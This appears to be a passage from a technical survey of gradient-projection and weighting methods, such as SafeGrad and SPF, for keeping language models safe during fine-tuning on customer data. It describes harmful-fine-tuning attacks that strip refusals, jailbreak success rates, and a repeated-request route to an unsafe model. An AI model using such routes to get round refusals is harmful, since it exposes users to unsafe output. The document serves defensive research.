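The average is lowest at the two ends and highest in the middle. Other weights move the peak, but the minimum is always at one end, so a weighted sum gives either a safe model that has not learned the task or an unsafe one that has. The gradient of the average is zero at x = 0.5, but training that starts at 0.51 moves to 1. MGDA would stay at 0.5, but it would also stay at any other starting point, because every x is Pareto optimal. It therefore produces a balanced model only if training starts with one.

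Any point where MGDA stops is also a stationary point of some fixed weighted sum, because the weights that make the combined gradient zero can serve as the fixed weights. MGDA's advantage is that it can stay at points that are not minima of that sum. In theory, CAGrad with c below 1 lacks this advantage, since it converges to stationary points of the average loss.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examines when fixed weights fail to reach some trade-offs in two-layer linear networks, where k tasks share a hidden layer and each task has its own output. If the shared layer has at least k units, every task can reach its best training loss at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. With fewer units, the tasks compete and the set of achievable losses consists of several curved surfaces. A balanced model can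 lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, which no fixed weights can reach.

For a shared layer with one unit, fixed weights can reach the whole front only if the tasks' vectors of best predictions can be made to have no negative correlations between them, by reversing the signs of some vectors if necessary. With three tasks, this is impossible if the product of the three correlations is negative, because reversing one vector changes the sign of two correlations and leaves the product unchanged. With many tasks whose predictions point in random directions, the condition almost never holds.

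But with two tasks the condition always holds, because reversing one vector is enough. So in this simple setting, a weighted sum of one task loss and one safety loss reaches every Pareto optimal model. The one-parameter example shows that this can fail for other models with two objectives. A language model also differs from these networks because it has a single output for each prompt. If a customer's data contains an answer to a harmful request and the safety data contains a refusal of the same request, the two losses conflict however large the model is.

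Hu and colleagues tested the theory on a network with a one-unit shared layer that predicted three torques from robot-arm data. They trained 100,000 models with random fixed weights on the three tasks, and nearly all of these did well on only one or two tasks. MGDA and a faster variant each found a balanced model that the fixed weights had missed. This shows that the limit can matter in practice, though the network was far smaller than any used for language. Hu and colleagues object that Xin and colleagues support their case with a theorem about convex losses, which does not explain results from neural networks. They do not reject Xin and colleagues' measurements or recommend MGDA in particular.

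As a remedy, they propose training two models with different weights and choosing between them at random for each input. In the one-parameter example, choosing x = 0 half the time and x = 1 otherwise gives an average loss of 0.5 on each objective, which is better than the balanced model's 0.75. This would be a bad way to provide safety, because a user who repeated a harmful request five times would have a 97% chance of reaching the unsafe model at least once.

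Tchebycheff scalarization can reach the balanced model with a single network. It minimizes the largest of the weighted losses,

maxᵢ wᵢ (Lᵢ − zᵢ),

where zᵢ is a value at or just below the lowest that loss i can reach. In the example, equal weights give x = 0.5, as the last column of the table shows. Doubling the safety weight relative to the task weight gives x = 0.27, where the safety loss is half the task loss. Under this rule, every minimizer is at least weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is strictly better on all the losses, and some choice of weights reaches every such model.

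To avoid the kinks that slow training on this maximum, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace it with

μ log Σ exp( wᵢ (Lᵢ − zᵢ) / μ ),

which approaches the maximum as μ shrinks. They prove that under mild conditions this can still reach every Pareto optimal model if μ is small enough. In the example with equal weights, the balanced model is the minimum at μ = 0.1 but not at μ = 0.25. The gradient of this function is again a weighted sum of the separate gradients, and the objective with the largest weighted loss gets extra weight. The weights come from the loss values, so one gradient computation per step is enough. As with the other methods, the guarantee for neural networks covers only Pareto stationarity.

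In Lin and colleagues' tests on NYUv2 indoor scenes, the smooth Tchebycheff rule improved on separate networks for each task by an average of 8.5%, compared with 5.8% for CAGrad, 1.1% for PCGrad and 0.9% for equal weights. The original Tchebycheff rule did 5.7% worse than separate networks. DB-MTL, a more recent gradient method, did slightly better than the smooth rule, at 8.9%. On a dataset of molecular properties the two were nearly tied, but DB-MTL took more than four times as long. These comparisons used equal weights without tuning, so they do not show that the smooth rule beats the best fixed weighted sum.

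### A fair baseline for safety

The two sides of this dispute contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Hu and colleagues prove that fixed weights can miss some Pareto optimal models, but on the standard benchmarks, Xin and colleagues found no missed models that the other methods could reach.

It is less certain that this carries over to language-model safety. Xin and colleagues' translation experiments are the closest evidence, but they used small models trained from scratch on tens of millions of examples. Safety fine-tuning starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests and often stops after a few epochs, well before any weighted loss reaches its minimum. The theorems about which minima fixed weights can reach therefore have little bearing on it, and the path of training may matter more. Changing the weights during training could have an advantage in such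 short runs, but a developer can establish this only by comparing it with tuned fixed weights.

The comparison is practical when there is one task objective and one safety objective. The fixed-weight loss is the task loss plus ρ times the safety loss, and the developer should try a wide range of ρ because the two losses may differ greatly in size. Seven values from 0.03 to 30, each with three learning rates, would take 21 runs. The developer should give the gradient method a similar tuning budget and choose all settings using prompts that are not in the final test. Gradient-conflict methods may act partly as regularizers, so the baseline should also include some shorter runs, which might preserve safety simply by changing the model less.

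The developer can then plot task performance against safety for all the runs. A gradient method is worth its overhead if it gives a safer model than any fixed-weight run with the same task performance, and if the difference is larger than the variation from repeating runs or slightly changing the learning rate. If its result falls on the fixed-weight curve, ordinary training with a suitable ρ gives the same trade-off.

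## Computing the update on a large model: cost, adapters and optimizers

A gradient-conflict method needs a separate gradient for each objective. On a large model, this can take much more memory than training on a weighted sum of the losses, and sometimes more time. Low-rank adapters make the extra memory almost negligible. The optimizer is a harder problem because Adam and AdamW, the usual choices for language models, rescale the update after the projection. The rescaled step can raise the safety loss even when the projected gradient would have lowered it.

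### Memory and computation

Training on a weighted sum of the objectives takes one backward pass through the network per step to compute the gradient. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad need one backward pass and one stored gradient per objective.

In 16-bit precision, each gradient entry takes two bytes, so the gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. A rank-8 adapter for such a model has about 20 million parameters, so its gradient takes about 40 MB. Storing separate gradients for 40 objectives would take 640 GB for the full model and 1.6 GB for the adapter.

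Adapters save much less time than memory, because the backward pass still runs through the frozen layers. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token when all the weights are trainable, and about two when most are frozen. Training an adapter therefore gives a gradient with 400 times fewer entries but only roughly halves the work of the backward pass.

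Computing a separate gradient for each objective adds a lot of computation only when the objectives share examples. In CelebA, every photograph has 40 labels, so PCGrad needs 40 backward passes through the shared network, while a weighted sum needs one. Task and safety losses usually come from different prompts, and the model has to process both sets with either method. Two backward passes over 10 examples each take about as many operations as one pass over 20, though small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

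The projection takes little arithmetic. An inner product of two 8-billion-entry gradients takes about 16 billion operations, while a backward pass over one 500-token example takes about 16 trillion. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad can all compute their weights from the inner products between the original gradients, and 40 objectives have only 820 of these, including the squared lengths. It is safer to add up the products in 32-bit precision, because rounding errors could otherwise obscure a cosine as small as −0.05.

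### Accumulated batches and many devices

When a batch does not fit in memory, developers split it into micro-batches and add their gradients in one buffer before updating the model. A gradient-conflict method needs one buffer per objective and should project only after adding up all the micro-batches. Suppose the safety gradient has length 1, and the gradients of two task micro-batches have inner products of +1 and −1 with it. These average zero, so the full task gradient does not conflict with the safety gradient. Projecting each micro-batch separately would change the inner products to +1 and 0, which average 0.5, and so would change the task gradient needlessly.

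When several devices each process part of the batch, they also have to average each objective's gradient across devices before testing for conflict, so two objectives double the amount of gradient data the devices exchange.

For very large models, developers often split the parameters and gradients across devices as well. With eight devices, a second 16 GB gradient takes 2 GB on each. Each device can compute the inner products for its own slice, and the devices then add up a few numbers. If some parameters exist on several devices, the devices must count them only once. The extra backward pass requires more communication, because the devices usually have to exchange the parameters again to run it.

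SPF, the safety-preserving method from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, is harder to distribute. It needs a singular value decomposition of the safety gradient for each weight matrix, so if a matrix is split across devices, they have to gather its full gradient or use a distributed decomposition.

### Overheads outside safety

PCGrad's 35-fold slowdown on CelebA is at the high end of the published figures. Kurin and colleagues found that MGDA, IMTL and GradDrop took only 1.05 to 2.4 times as long as the plain sum on that dataset, because they compared gradients with respect to the last shared activation instead of the parameters. This shortcut works in networks with a shared body and a separate output for each task, and it requires a short backward pass for each task and one full pass at the end. On CityScapes, where the shared activation is large compared with the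 number of parameters, the three methods took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the plain sum.

The shortcut does not work for safety fine-tuning, because the task and safety losses use different prompts and so share no activation to compare. It was also unavailable on the 50 robot tasks, where the network shares all its parameters. A run with the plain sum took about 15 hours on those tasks, while PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop each took more than a week.

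Kurin and colleagues did not test CAGrad. It needs the same gradients as MGDA and little extra arithmetic, so it should take about as much compute as MGDA without the shortcut.

FAMO, which uses the loss values to adjust the weight on each objective, needs only one backward pass per step. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *FAMO* that its time and memory per step do not grow with the number of objectives, while those of earlier gradient methods grow in proportion to it. Measuring how far each loss has fallen on the same batch takes an extra forward pass. With one task and one safety objective, FAMO mainly saves the memory for one gradient, which is 16 GB for the full model but only 40 MB for an adapter. However, the developer can no longer test for gradient conflict at each step.

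### Overheads in safety fine-tuning

Three methods that use projection for safety have published figures for computational resource use. The setups and units differ, so only the ratios to plain fine-tuning are roughly comparable.

| Method | Plain fine-tuning | With the method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss | 7.32 GB-hours | 14.43 GB-hours | 2.0 |
| SafeGrad with a reference model | 7.32 GB-hours | 27.71 GB-hours | 3.8 |
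| SPF | 1.26 GPU-hours | 1.61 GPU-hours | 1.3 |
| OGPSA | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 56 min | 1.6 |

Yi and colleagues measure SafeGrad's resource use as GPU memory multiplied by time. Most of the first doubling probably comes from the safety examples rather than the projection, since SafeGrad processes a safety batch along with every task batch. A weighted sum with the same safety batches would use nearly as much, but Yi and colleagues did not time one. Lisa, an earlier defence that alternates between task and safety data, used 18.31 GB-hours.

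The second doubling comes from SafeGrad's default KL safety loss. Yi and colleagues attribute it to the separate copy of the original model that this loss needs and the additional forward pass through that copy. A developer who trains an adapter could avoid the separate copy, because switching the adapter off restores the original model. With a fixed set of 100 safety examples, the developer could also compute the original model's probabilities once and store them. At 100 response tokens per example and a vocabulary of 250,000, the stored probabilities would take about 5 GB in 16-bit precision.

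SPF adds one safety example per step, which increases the data by less than 2% but GPU time by 28%. Most of the extra time presumably comes from the separate backward pass and the matrix decompositions, which need more compute as SPF removes more safety directions. The paper recommends removing 10 to 20. SPF still took slightly less time than SafeTune, which trains on a weighted sum with 1,000 safety examples and took 1.66 GPU-hours.

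OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), by Sun and colleagues, protects general ability during safety training. It saves time by reusing its reference gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, it computes them on two small general datasets and refreshes them every 30 steps. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA processes 11% more input tokens than plain fine-tuning but takes 61% more time, so the token count understates the overhead. They do not report how much time each part of the method takes. OGPSA also keeps two reference directions in memory between refreshes, which would take 32 GB if they covered all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

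OGPSA refreshes the reference gradients every five steps with DPO, so its relative overhead is probably higher than with supervised fine-tuning, the only case Sun and colleagues timed. They trained on eight GPUs and list overhead in distributed settings as a limitation, but did not measure it separately.

### How Adam can undo a projection

Adam keeps a moving average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters whose gradients are usually large take smaller steps relative to those gradients. Ignoring momentum, Adam turns an update vector u into D u, where D multiplies each coordinate by its own positive factor. With step size h and safety gradient g₂, the safety loss then changes by about −h g₂ · (D u). Since g₂ · (D u) can be negative even when g₂ · u is positive, Adam's rescaling can make an update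 that would have lowered the safety loss raise it instead.

In the two-parameter example, one-way projection turns the task gradient into (2.56, 1.92). Adding the safety gradient (−0.6, 0.8) gives the update (1.96, 2.72), which has an inner product of 1.0 with the safety gradient. If Adam scales the second coordinate by 0.25 relative to the first, the update becomes (1.96, 0.68) and the inner product becomes −0.63, so a step size of 0.01 raises the safety loss by 0.006 instead of lowering it by 0.010. Any relative scaling below 0.54 would raise the safety loss.

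Even without projection, Adam's scaling can make an update raise a loss that it would otherwise lower. *UP-MOPD* (2026), a paper on training one model from several specialized teachers, gives an example with the gradients (2, −1) and (0, 3). Their average, (1, 1), lowers both losses under plain gradient descent. But if Adam scales the second coordinate more than twice as much as the first, the first loss rises.

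SafeGrad adds the safety gradient to the update, which provides some margin against the effect of Adam's rescaling. In the running example, after rescaling, the projected task gradient contributes −1.15 to the inner product and the safety gradient contributes +0.52. The total would be positive if the safety gradient had a weight above about 2.2. SPF has no such margin because it does not add the safety gradient when it projects.

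*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a projection Adam undoes. The paper projects the gradients that train a model to stop refusing harmless requests, so that they do not interfere with refusals of harmful ones. After Adam rescales the projected gradient, the paper calculates the share of its length that lies in the protected directions and compares this with the share for the unprojected gradient. In the example, the shares are 0.44 with projection and 0.60 without, so the projection has lost most of its effect. The measure ignores sign, so it also counts components in the protected directions that could help safety.

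Momentum causes a separate error, because the step also contains updates from earlier in training, when the safety gradient pointed in a different direction. Suppose the running average of past updates has an inner product of −1 with the current safety gradient, and the new update has an inner product of +1. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, the new average has an inner product of −0.8. With a momentum of 0.5, which SPF uses, it is zero. Weight decay in AdamW also moves every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and the projection does not correct for this either.

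SafeGrad and SPF both train with AdamW, although SPF's proofs assume plain gradient descent and Yi and colleagues write SafeGrad's update as a plain gradient step. Both methods still kept models much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, so AdamW evidently does not make them ineffective. But SPF's bound on how far the safety loss can drift does not apply to the models in its experiments.

### Making the actual step respect safety

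One remedy is to project Adam's proposed step instead of the gradient. *UP-MOPD* does this, and shows that the two projections are equivalent under plain gradient descent but can differ under AdamW. In the example, Adam's proposed step is along (1.96, 0.68). Adding 0.63 times the safety gradient gives (1.58, 1.19), whose inner product with the safety gradient is zero. Projecting the step also accounts for momentum, and for weight decay if the projection comes after it. However, the developer has to modify the optimizer and keep the safety gradient until Adam has computed its step. The correction can also make large changes to parameters that Adam would have moved only slightly.

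Another option is to project the gradient using an inner product that matches Adam's scaling. If g₂ · (D g₁) is negative, the developer replaces the task gradient g₁ with

g₁ − [g₂ · (D g₁) / g₂ · (D g₂)] g₂.

After Adam's scaling, the result has an inner product of exactly zero with the safety gradient. In the example, the result is (1.23, 3.69) before scaling and (1.23, 0.92) after. Adam already stores the values needed to compute D, so the extra memory is small. But D changes slightly when Adam processes the new gradient, and the formula does not account for momentum. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) uses a similar idea to project parameters back into an allowed region. It measures distance with Adam's scaling and proves convergence under that measure.

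A developer can handle momentum separately by keeping a moving average of each objective's gradient and testing those averages for conflict. Each extra average takes 32 GB in 32-bit precision for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 80 MB for the adapter. The averages lag behind the current gradients, so testing them does not guarantee that a given step is safe.

Keeping the safety correction out of Adam's averages also prevents one large safety gradient from slowing later task learning. *AdamO* (2026) describes this problem for a different extra term, in reinforcement learning from recorded data. Suppose a parameter's gradient usually has magnitude 1 but reaches 100 on a single step. With Adam's usual averaging rate of 0.999, the parameter's next steps shrink by a factor of 3.3, and 1,000 steps later they are still less than half their normal size. *AdamO* applies its correction after Adam and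 limits it to a fixed fraction of the length of Adam's step. Such a limit would keep a safety correction from dominating training, but might also leave part of the conflict in place.

Before choosing a remedy, a developer can check whether the problem occurs, by recording the inner product between the safety gradient and the actual change in the parameters. For an adapter, this requires one extra 40 MB copy. If the change rarely points towards higher safety loss, the ordinary projection is probably good enough.

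### Whole-vector and layer-wise projection

Whole-vector projection makes the task gradient orthogonal to the safety gradient overall, but not necessarily within each layer, and Adam can easily upset the balance between layers. Suppose a model has two layers, the safety gradient has length 1 in each, and the task gradient's inner product with it is +1 in the first layer and −3 in the second. The table shows the inner products after different projections of the task gradient.

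| Projection | First layer | Second layer | Total | Total if Adam halves the first layer's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Whole vector, as in SafeGrad | +2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Each layer tested separately | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| SPF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPF tests the whole vector for conflict but projects each weight matrix separately, so it also removes the part of the task gradient that would have improved safety in the first layer. (The table assumes that SPF keeps all the directions of the safety gradient.) Testing each layer separately keeps that part, and also catches conflicts in one layer that are outweighed by agreement in others. Layer-wise projection still protects safety when each layer's update is rescaled by a single factor. Adam's scaling also varies within layers, so the protection is only partial.

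Layer-wise projection always removes at least as much of the task gradient as whole-vector projection. In the table, it removes a squared length of 9, compared with 2 for the whole vector. With very small groups, it can remove the entire task gradient. This would happen in the two-parameter example if each parameter were its own layer, and adding the safety gradient would then raise the task loss. Wang and colleagues got better translation results with layer-wise projection, which is encouraging, but their experiments did not involve a protected safety objective.

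Layer-wise projection can also save memory. The developer can compute the safety gradient first, then project each layer's task gradient as the backward pass produces it and add the result to the buffer that holds the safety gradient. Whole-vector projection requires the inner product over all layers first, so both full gradients must be in memory at once. The saving disappears if the developer accumulates the task gradient over several micro-batches.

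The choice of groups needs particular care with adapters. A rank-8 adapter has a matrix A with eight rows, so its gradient has at most eight directions for SPF to remove. Removing the recommended 10 to 20 would usually delete A's entire task gradient whenever SPF detected a conflict. A developer who uses SPF with a rank-8 adapter should remove fewer than eight directions or increase the rank.

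## Keeping a model safe while fine-tuning it on user data

A provider that fine-tunes models on customers' data rarely knows in advance how much of that data is harmful, and a small amount of harmful data can undo a model's safety training. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, 50 of which contained answers to harmful requests. The model then gave unsafe responses to 34.9% of harmful test prompts. With 100 harmful examples, it gave unsafe responses to 51.0%.

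SafeInstr, the simplest defence, mixes safety examples into the customer's data. It kept the harmful score at 3.1% with 50 harmful examples, but the score rose to 37.5% with 250. An amount of safety data that is enough for one customer can therefore be too little for another. SafeGrad and SPF project the task gradient whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient, so the strength of the correction depends on the data. NeuronGuard also uses projection, but it sometimes alters the safety gradient instead of the task gradient.

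### How SafeGrad sets the safety weight

At every step, SafeGrad adds ρ times the safety gradient g₂ to the task gradient g₁, after projecting g₁ if the two conflict. By default, ρ = 1. Written out, the update on a conflicting step is

g₁ + (ρ + |cos| × |g₁| / |g₂|) g₂.

This is a weighted sum whose safety weight grows with the conflict and with the length of the task gradient relative to the safety gradient. In the two-parameter example, the cosine is −0.6 and the task gradient is four times as long as the safety gradient, so the weight is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. At a cosine of −0.05, which Yi and colleagues measured with 25% harmful data, a task gradient 50 times as long as the safety gradient would give a weight of 3.5.

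To first order, the safety loss falls by h ρ |g₂|² on every conflicting step, however strongly the two gradients conflict. The task loss is not guaranteed to fall, and in the example it would rise if ρ were above about 4.3.

The projection matters most when the safety gradient is small. SafeGrad's default safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model, and its gradient is small early in training. Suppose x measures how far the model has moved in a direction that harmful data favours, and the task gradient pushes x upwards with constant size p. The KL loss is about ½Hx², where H is its curvature, so its gradient is Hx. With a fixed weight ρ on the KL loss, x rises until the two weighted gradients balance, at x = p / (ρH). More harmful data increases p, so the model drifts further.

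With SafeGrad, the first step moves x to hp, because the safety gradient is zero at the start. From then on the gradients conflict, so the projection removes the task gradient's effect on x and the safety gradient moves x back towards zero. If p, H and ρ are all 1 and the step size h is 0.01, x can reach 1 with fixed weights but never exceeds 0.01 with SafeGrad.

But a weighted sum with ρ = 100 would also hold x at 0.01. In a real model, each SafeGrad projection acts on only one direction out of millions, so it protects less completely than in this example.

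### SafeGrad's results

Yi and colleagues tested datasets in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task, by default labelling film reviews. They trained for ten epochs and gave 100 safety examples to each defence that needed them. They then used another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table shows harmful scores for Gemma-3-4B, with the average task accuracy in the last column.

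| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 32.84 | 94.08 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 15.16 | 93.58 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 11.70 | 93.39 |
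| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 93.71 |

BESA trains the model to refuse when a secret trigger is present, and the provider then adds the trigger to users' prompts. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when the model is in use. When 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, SafeInstr and PTST are about as safe as SafeGrad. SafeGrad's advantage is that its score barely changes as that share grows.

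The results were similar on the other models, with average harmful scores of 2.92% for Llama-3-8B and 5.78% for Qwen2.5-7B. They also held on other tasks. On mathematics problems, SafeGrad was more accurate than plain fine-tuning (66.2% compared with 60.0%). SafeGrad may have preserved skills that plain fine-tuning damaged, but Yi and colleagues do not give the original model's accuracy, which would help to check this.

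The paper doesn't give the original model's harmful score, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 4% comes from fine-tuning. It also doesn't report safety results for datasets with no harmful examples, which are presumably what most customers upload. With 1,000 test prompts, a score near 4% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The difference between 3.3% and 4.4% could therefore be noise, but the difference between 4% and 12% is much too large for that.

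### Is it the projection or the loss?

SafeGrad differs from earlier defences in two ways, the projection and the KL loss. Yi and colleagues report some of the combinations at 20% harmful data:

| Safety loss | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on refusals | 32.7 (SafeInstr) | 11.7 |
| KL divergence from the original model | not tested | 4.4 |

With projection, replacing the ordinary loss with the KL loss reduces the harmful score from 11.7% to 4.4%. The benefit is much larger when safety data is scarce. With only ten safety examples, the KL loss reduces the score from 31.5% to 4.6%. Yi and colleagues explain that the model learns a few particular refusals from the ordinary loss, whereas the KL loss trains it on the probabilities of every possible token. SafeGrad with the KL loss works about equally well with 10 to 200 safety examples.

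The effect of projection is harder to isolate, because SafeInstr also gives safety less weight. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 task examples, which is roughly a weighted sum with ρ = 0.1. SafeGrad draws ten safety examples and ten task examples at every step and uses ρ = 1. Over the whole run, SafeGrad trains on each safety example about 100 times, compared with ten times for SafeInstr. The fall from 32.7% to 11.7% could therefore come partly or mostly from the extra weight on safety.

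Much smaller changes in weight can affect safety. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* halved the weight on harmful examples during safety training, and a safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.86 (higher is safer).

Yi and colleagues did not test the KL loss in a weighted sum without projection, so their results do not show that SafeGrad needs the projection. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered SafeGrad's harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% and its task accuracy from 93.92% to 92.78%. Since the larger weight lowered task accuracy by only about one point, a weighted sum with a large ρ and without projection might be almost as safe and accurate as SafeGrad.

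Other groups have trained on sums of this kind. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL loss on safety-related tokens, with a weight of 3, to the ordinary task loss. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) measures attack success over a range of fixed weights for the fine-tuning loss and a KL loss, on two models with about three billion parameters each. Their models and data differ from SafeGrad's, so their scores can't fill the empty cell in the table. A direct test would be to run SafeGrad's own setup with and without projection at ρ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, which would take eight short runs.

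### SPF: protecting several directions with one example

SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning) needs only one safety example. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, this is the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" with a short refusal. At each step, SPF compares the task gradient with the gradient for this example. If they conflict, it takes the safety gradient Gₛ for each weight matrix and finds its top k left singular vectors, the directions that account for most of its energy. With these vectors as the columns of U, the task gradient G becomes

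G − U Uᵀ G.

If the gradients do not conflict, SPF leaves the task gradient unchanged. It never adds the safety gradient to the update, so it does not directly train on the refusal.

SafeGrad removes a single dimension from the whole model's gradient. SPF removes far more: with k = 10, it removes ten directions from every column of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, or 40,960 of 16.8 million dimensions. The left singular vectors describe how the refusal example would change the layer's output, while the right ones depend on the layer's input. Because SPF uses only the left ones, it blocks these output changes for any input, which may be why one example can protect against other kinds of harmful request.

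The main experiments train for five epochs on 100 harmful examples, on mathematics problems, or on database queries. The table gives the attack success rate on harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark.

| Model | Original | Harmful data: plain | Harmful data: SPF | Maths: plain | Maths: SPF | Code: plain | Code: SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
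| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.5% |

(The paper elsewhere gives 27.0% for Qwen after plain training on code.) SPF hardly affected what the models learned. Llama's mathematics accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.9% with plain fine-tuning and to 84.7% with SPF. Its score on database queries rose from 26.4% to 98.3% with plain fine-tuning and to 98.0% with SPF.

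After Llama was trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful data, its attack success rate was 97.4% with plain fine-tuning, 29.4% with SafeInstr (which the paper calls SafeTune), 12.6% with Lisa and 0.0% with SPF. DeepAlign, which limits changes to the first few tokens of a response, kept the rate at the original model's 1.5%, but used 256 safety examples. Longer training weakened the earlier defences. On harmful data alone, DeepAlign's attack success rate rose from 4.6% after five epochs to 26.4% after twenty.

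The paper argues that fixed weights cannot solve the problem because the best weight depends on the task. When Llama was trained with a range of weights on four kinds of task, the ranges that gave a good balance sometimes barely overlapped. This would be a problem for a provider with too many customers to tune the weight for each one. But the comparison with other defences lists only one result per method, so it does not show how well a weighted sum performs at its best weight. The description of the weights is also confusing, because α multiplies the safety loss in the formula, but raising α is described as making the model less safe.

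Some of the damage from harmless data may be avoidable without any special method. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings often cause this damage. In its experiments, choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps was enough to reduce the share of unsafe responses from a starting level of 16%. A provider should tune these settings for plain fine-tuning before crediting SPF with the whole improvement on mathematics or code.

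### Why safety ends better than it began

SPF can make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning, rather than only preventing damage. With harmful data, it leaves the model about as safe as before, but training Mistral on mathematics with SPF lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 1.8%. SPF also made Llama more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After training on database queries with SPF, the success rate of one such attack, DRA, fell from 73.5% to 17.6%.

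The paper's explanation is that SPF keeps task updates that improve safety and blocks those that would harm it. This can have a large effect even if the task data has nothing to do with safety. Suppose the cosine between the task and safety gradients averages −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the safety gradient keeps the same direction. Five epochs of mathematics data take about 585 steps at SPF's batch size of 64. Plain training would move the model about 12 step lengths away from safety. If SPF blocks the opposing part of every conflicting step and keeps the rest, the model moves about 7 step lengths towards safety. SPF is then in effect training on the refusal, because it keeps the random variation in the task gradients that favours safety.

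This explanation fits the difference between harmful and harmless data. With harmful data, the gradients strongly conflict, so few steps would help safety. The run also lasts only about ten steps, since it uses 100 examples in batches of 64 for five epochs. The attack success rate therefore ends very close to its original value. However, according to the paper, the rate fell towards zero in longer runs on all three datasets, including the harmful one, which selection explains less well.

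A small push towards refusing may make a large difference. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data and then trained them on a single safety example. This restored their safety to about its original level, however many harmful examples they had seen. The models did not become much safer than they were originally, so the result supports only part of the explanation for SPF.

According to the appendix of SPF's paper, the example responses it labels as SPF's come from a model that was fine-tuned in the ordinary way and then repaired with "one-shot fine-tuning". This repair trains the model on a refusal, which is a different procedure from the published algorithm. If any of the main results came from this procedure, training on the refusal could also explain why safety improved.

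Running SPF with the safety directions removed at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict, would test the selection explanation. If the model's safety then stayed near its original level, selection would probably be the cause of the improvement. Testing harmless requests that sound dangerous would also help, since a model that has become more likely to refuse in general would also score better on the attack tests. The paper's measurements of task performance and general knowledge would not reveal this problem.

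### Gaps in SPF's theory

Under SPF's first lemma, the projection keeps, on average, at least a fraction 1 − k/r of the task gradient's squared length, where r is the number of rows in the weight matrix. With k = 10 and r = 4,096, this is 99.8%. The lemma assumes that the safety directions are random and independent of the task gradient, in which case there would be no systematic conflict to remove. But the paper's case for SPF rests on its finding that the safety and task gradients tend to conflict.

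Without this assumption, SPF could remove much more of the gradient. On Llama, the top ten directions of the mathematics gradient account for 45% of its squared length, so removing ten safety directions could remove up to 45% if the two sets coincided. The measured accuracies suggest that little is actually lost, but the lemma doesn't explain why.

The bound on how far the safety loss can rise has a more serious gap. Its proof assumes an ideal projection that removes every component of the task gradient along the safety gradient, but SPF removes only the top k directions. With k = 10, these hold 85% of the safety gradient's energy on Llama, so the rest has √0.15, or 39%, of the gradient's length. The projected task gradient can therefore still have a cosine as low as −0.39 with the safety gradient, or −0.28 with k = 20. This means the first-order term that the proof sets to zero can raise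 the safety loss.

The bound also omits part of the effect of batch noise. Each SPF step includes the noise in the task gradient, whose variance is at most σ². If Lₛ is the limit on the curvature of the safety loss, this noise can raise the safety loss by ½ Lₛ h² σ² per step, or ½ Lₛ h² σ² T over T steps. The final formula contains only a smaller noise term, proportional to h³. With the step size recommended in the convergence theorem, which is proportional to 1/√T, the missing total does not shrink as training gets longer.

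The method can still work well in practice. Setting k = 10 stopped almost all the attacks. Increasing k to 100 or 1,000 protects more of the safety gradient, but it noticeably reduced mathematics accuracy. The choice of safety example mattered more than k. Examples about one kind of harm, such as hacking a Wi-Fi network, did not always protect against other kinds. Three general examples worked about as well as averaging the gradients of 64 safety examples.

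It is also uncertain whether SPF needs several directions per weight matrix. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* compared a similar low-rank projection with PCGrad during safety training. The low-rank method scored 0.95 and 0.981 on two safety tests, and PCGrad scored 0.96 and 0.977. This was a different stage of training, but the results give little reason to expect a large safety benefit from the extra directions.

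### Checking the safety loss after each step

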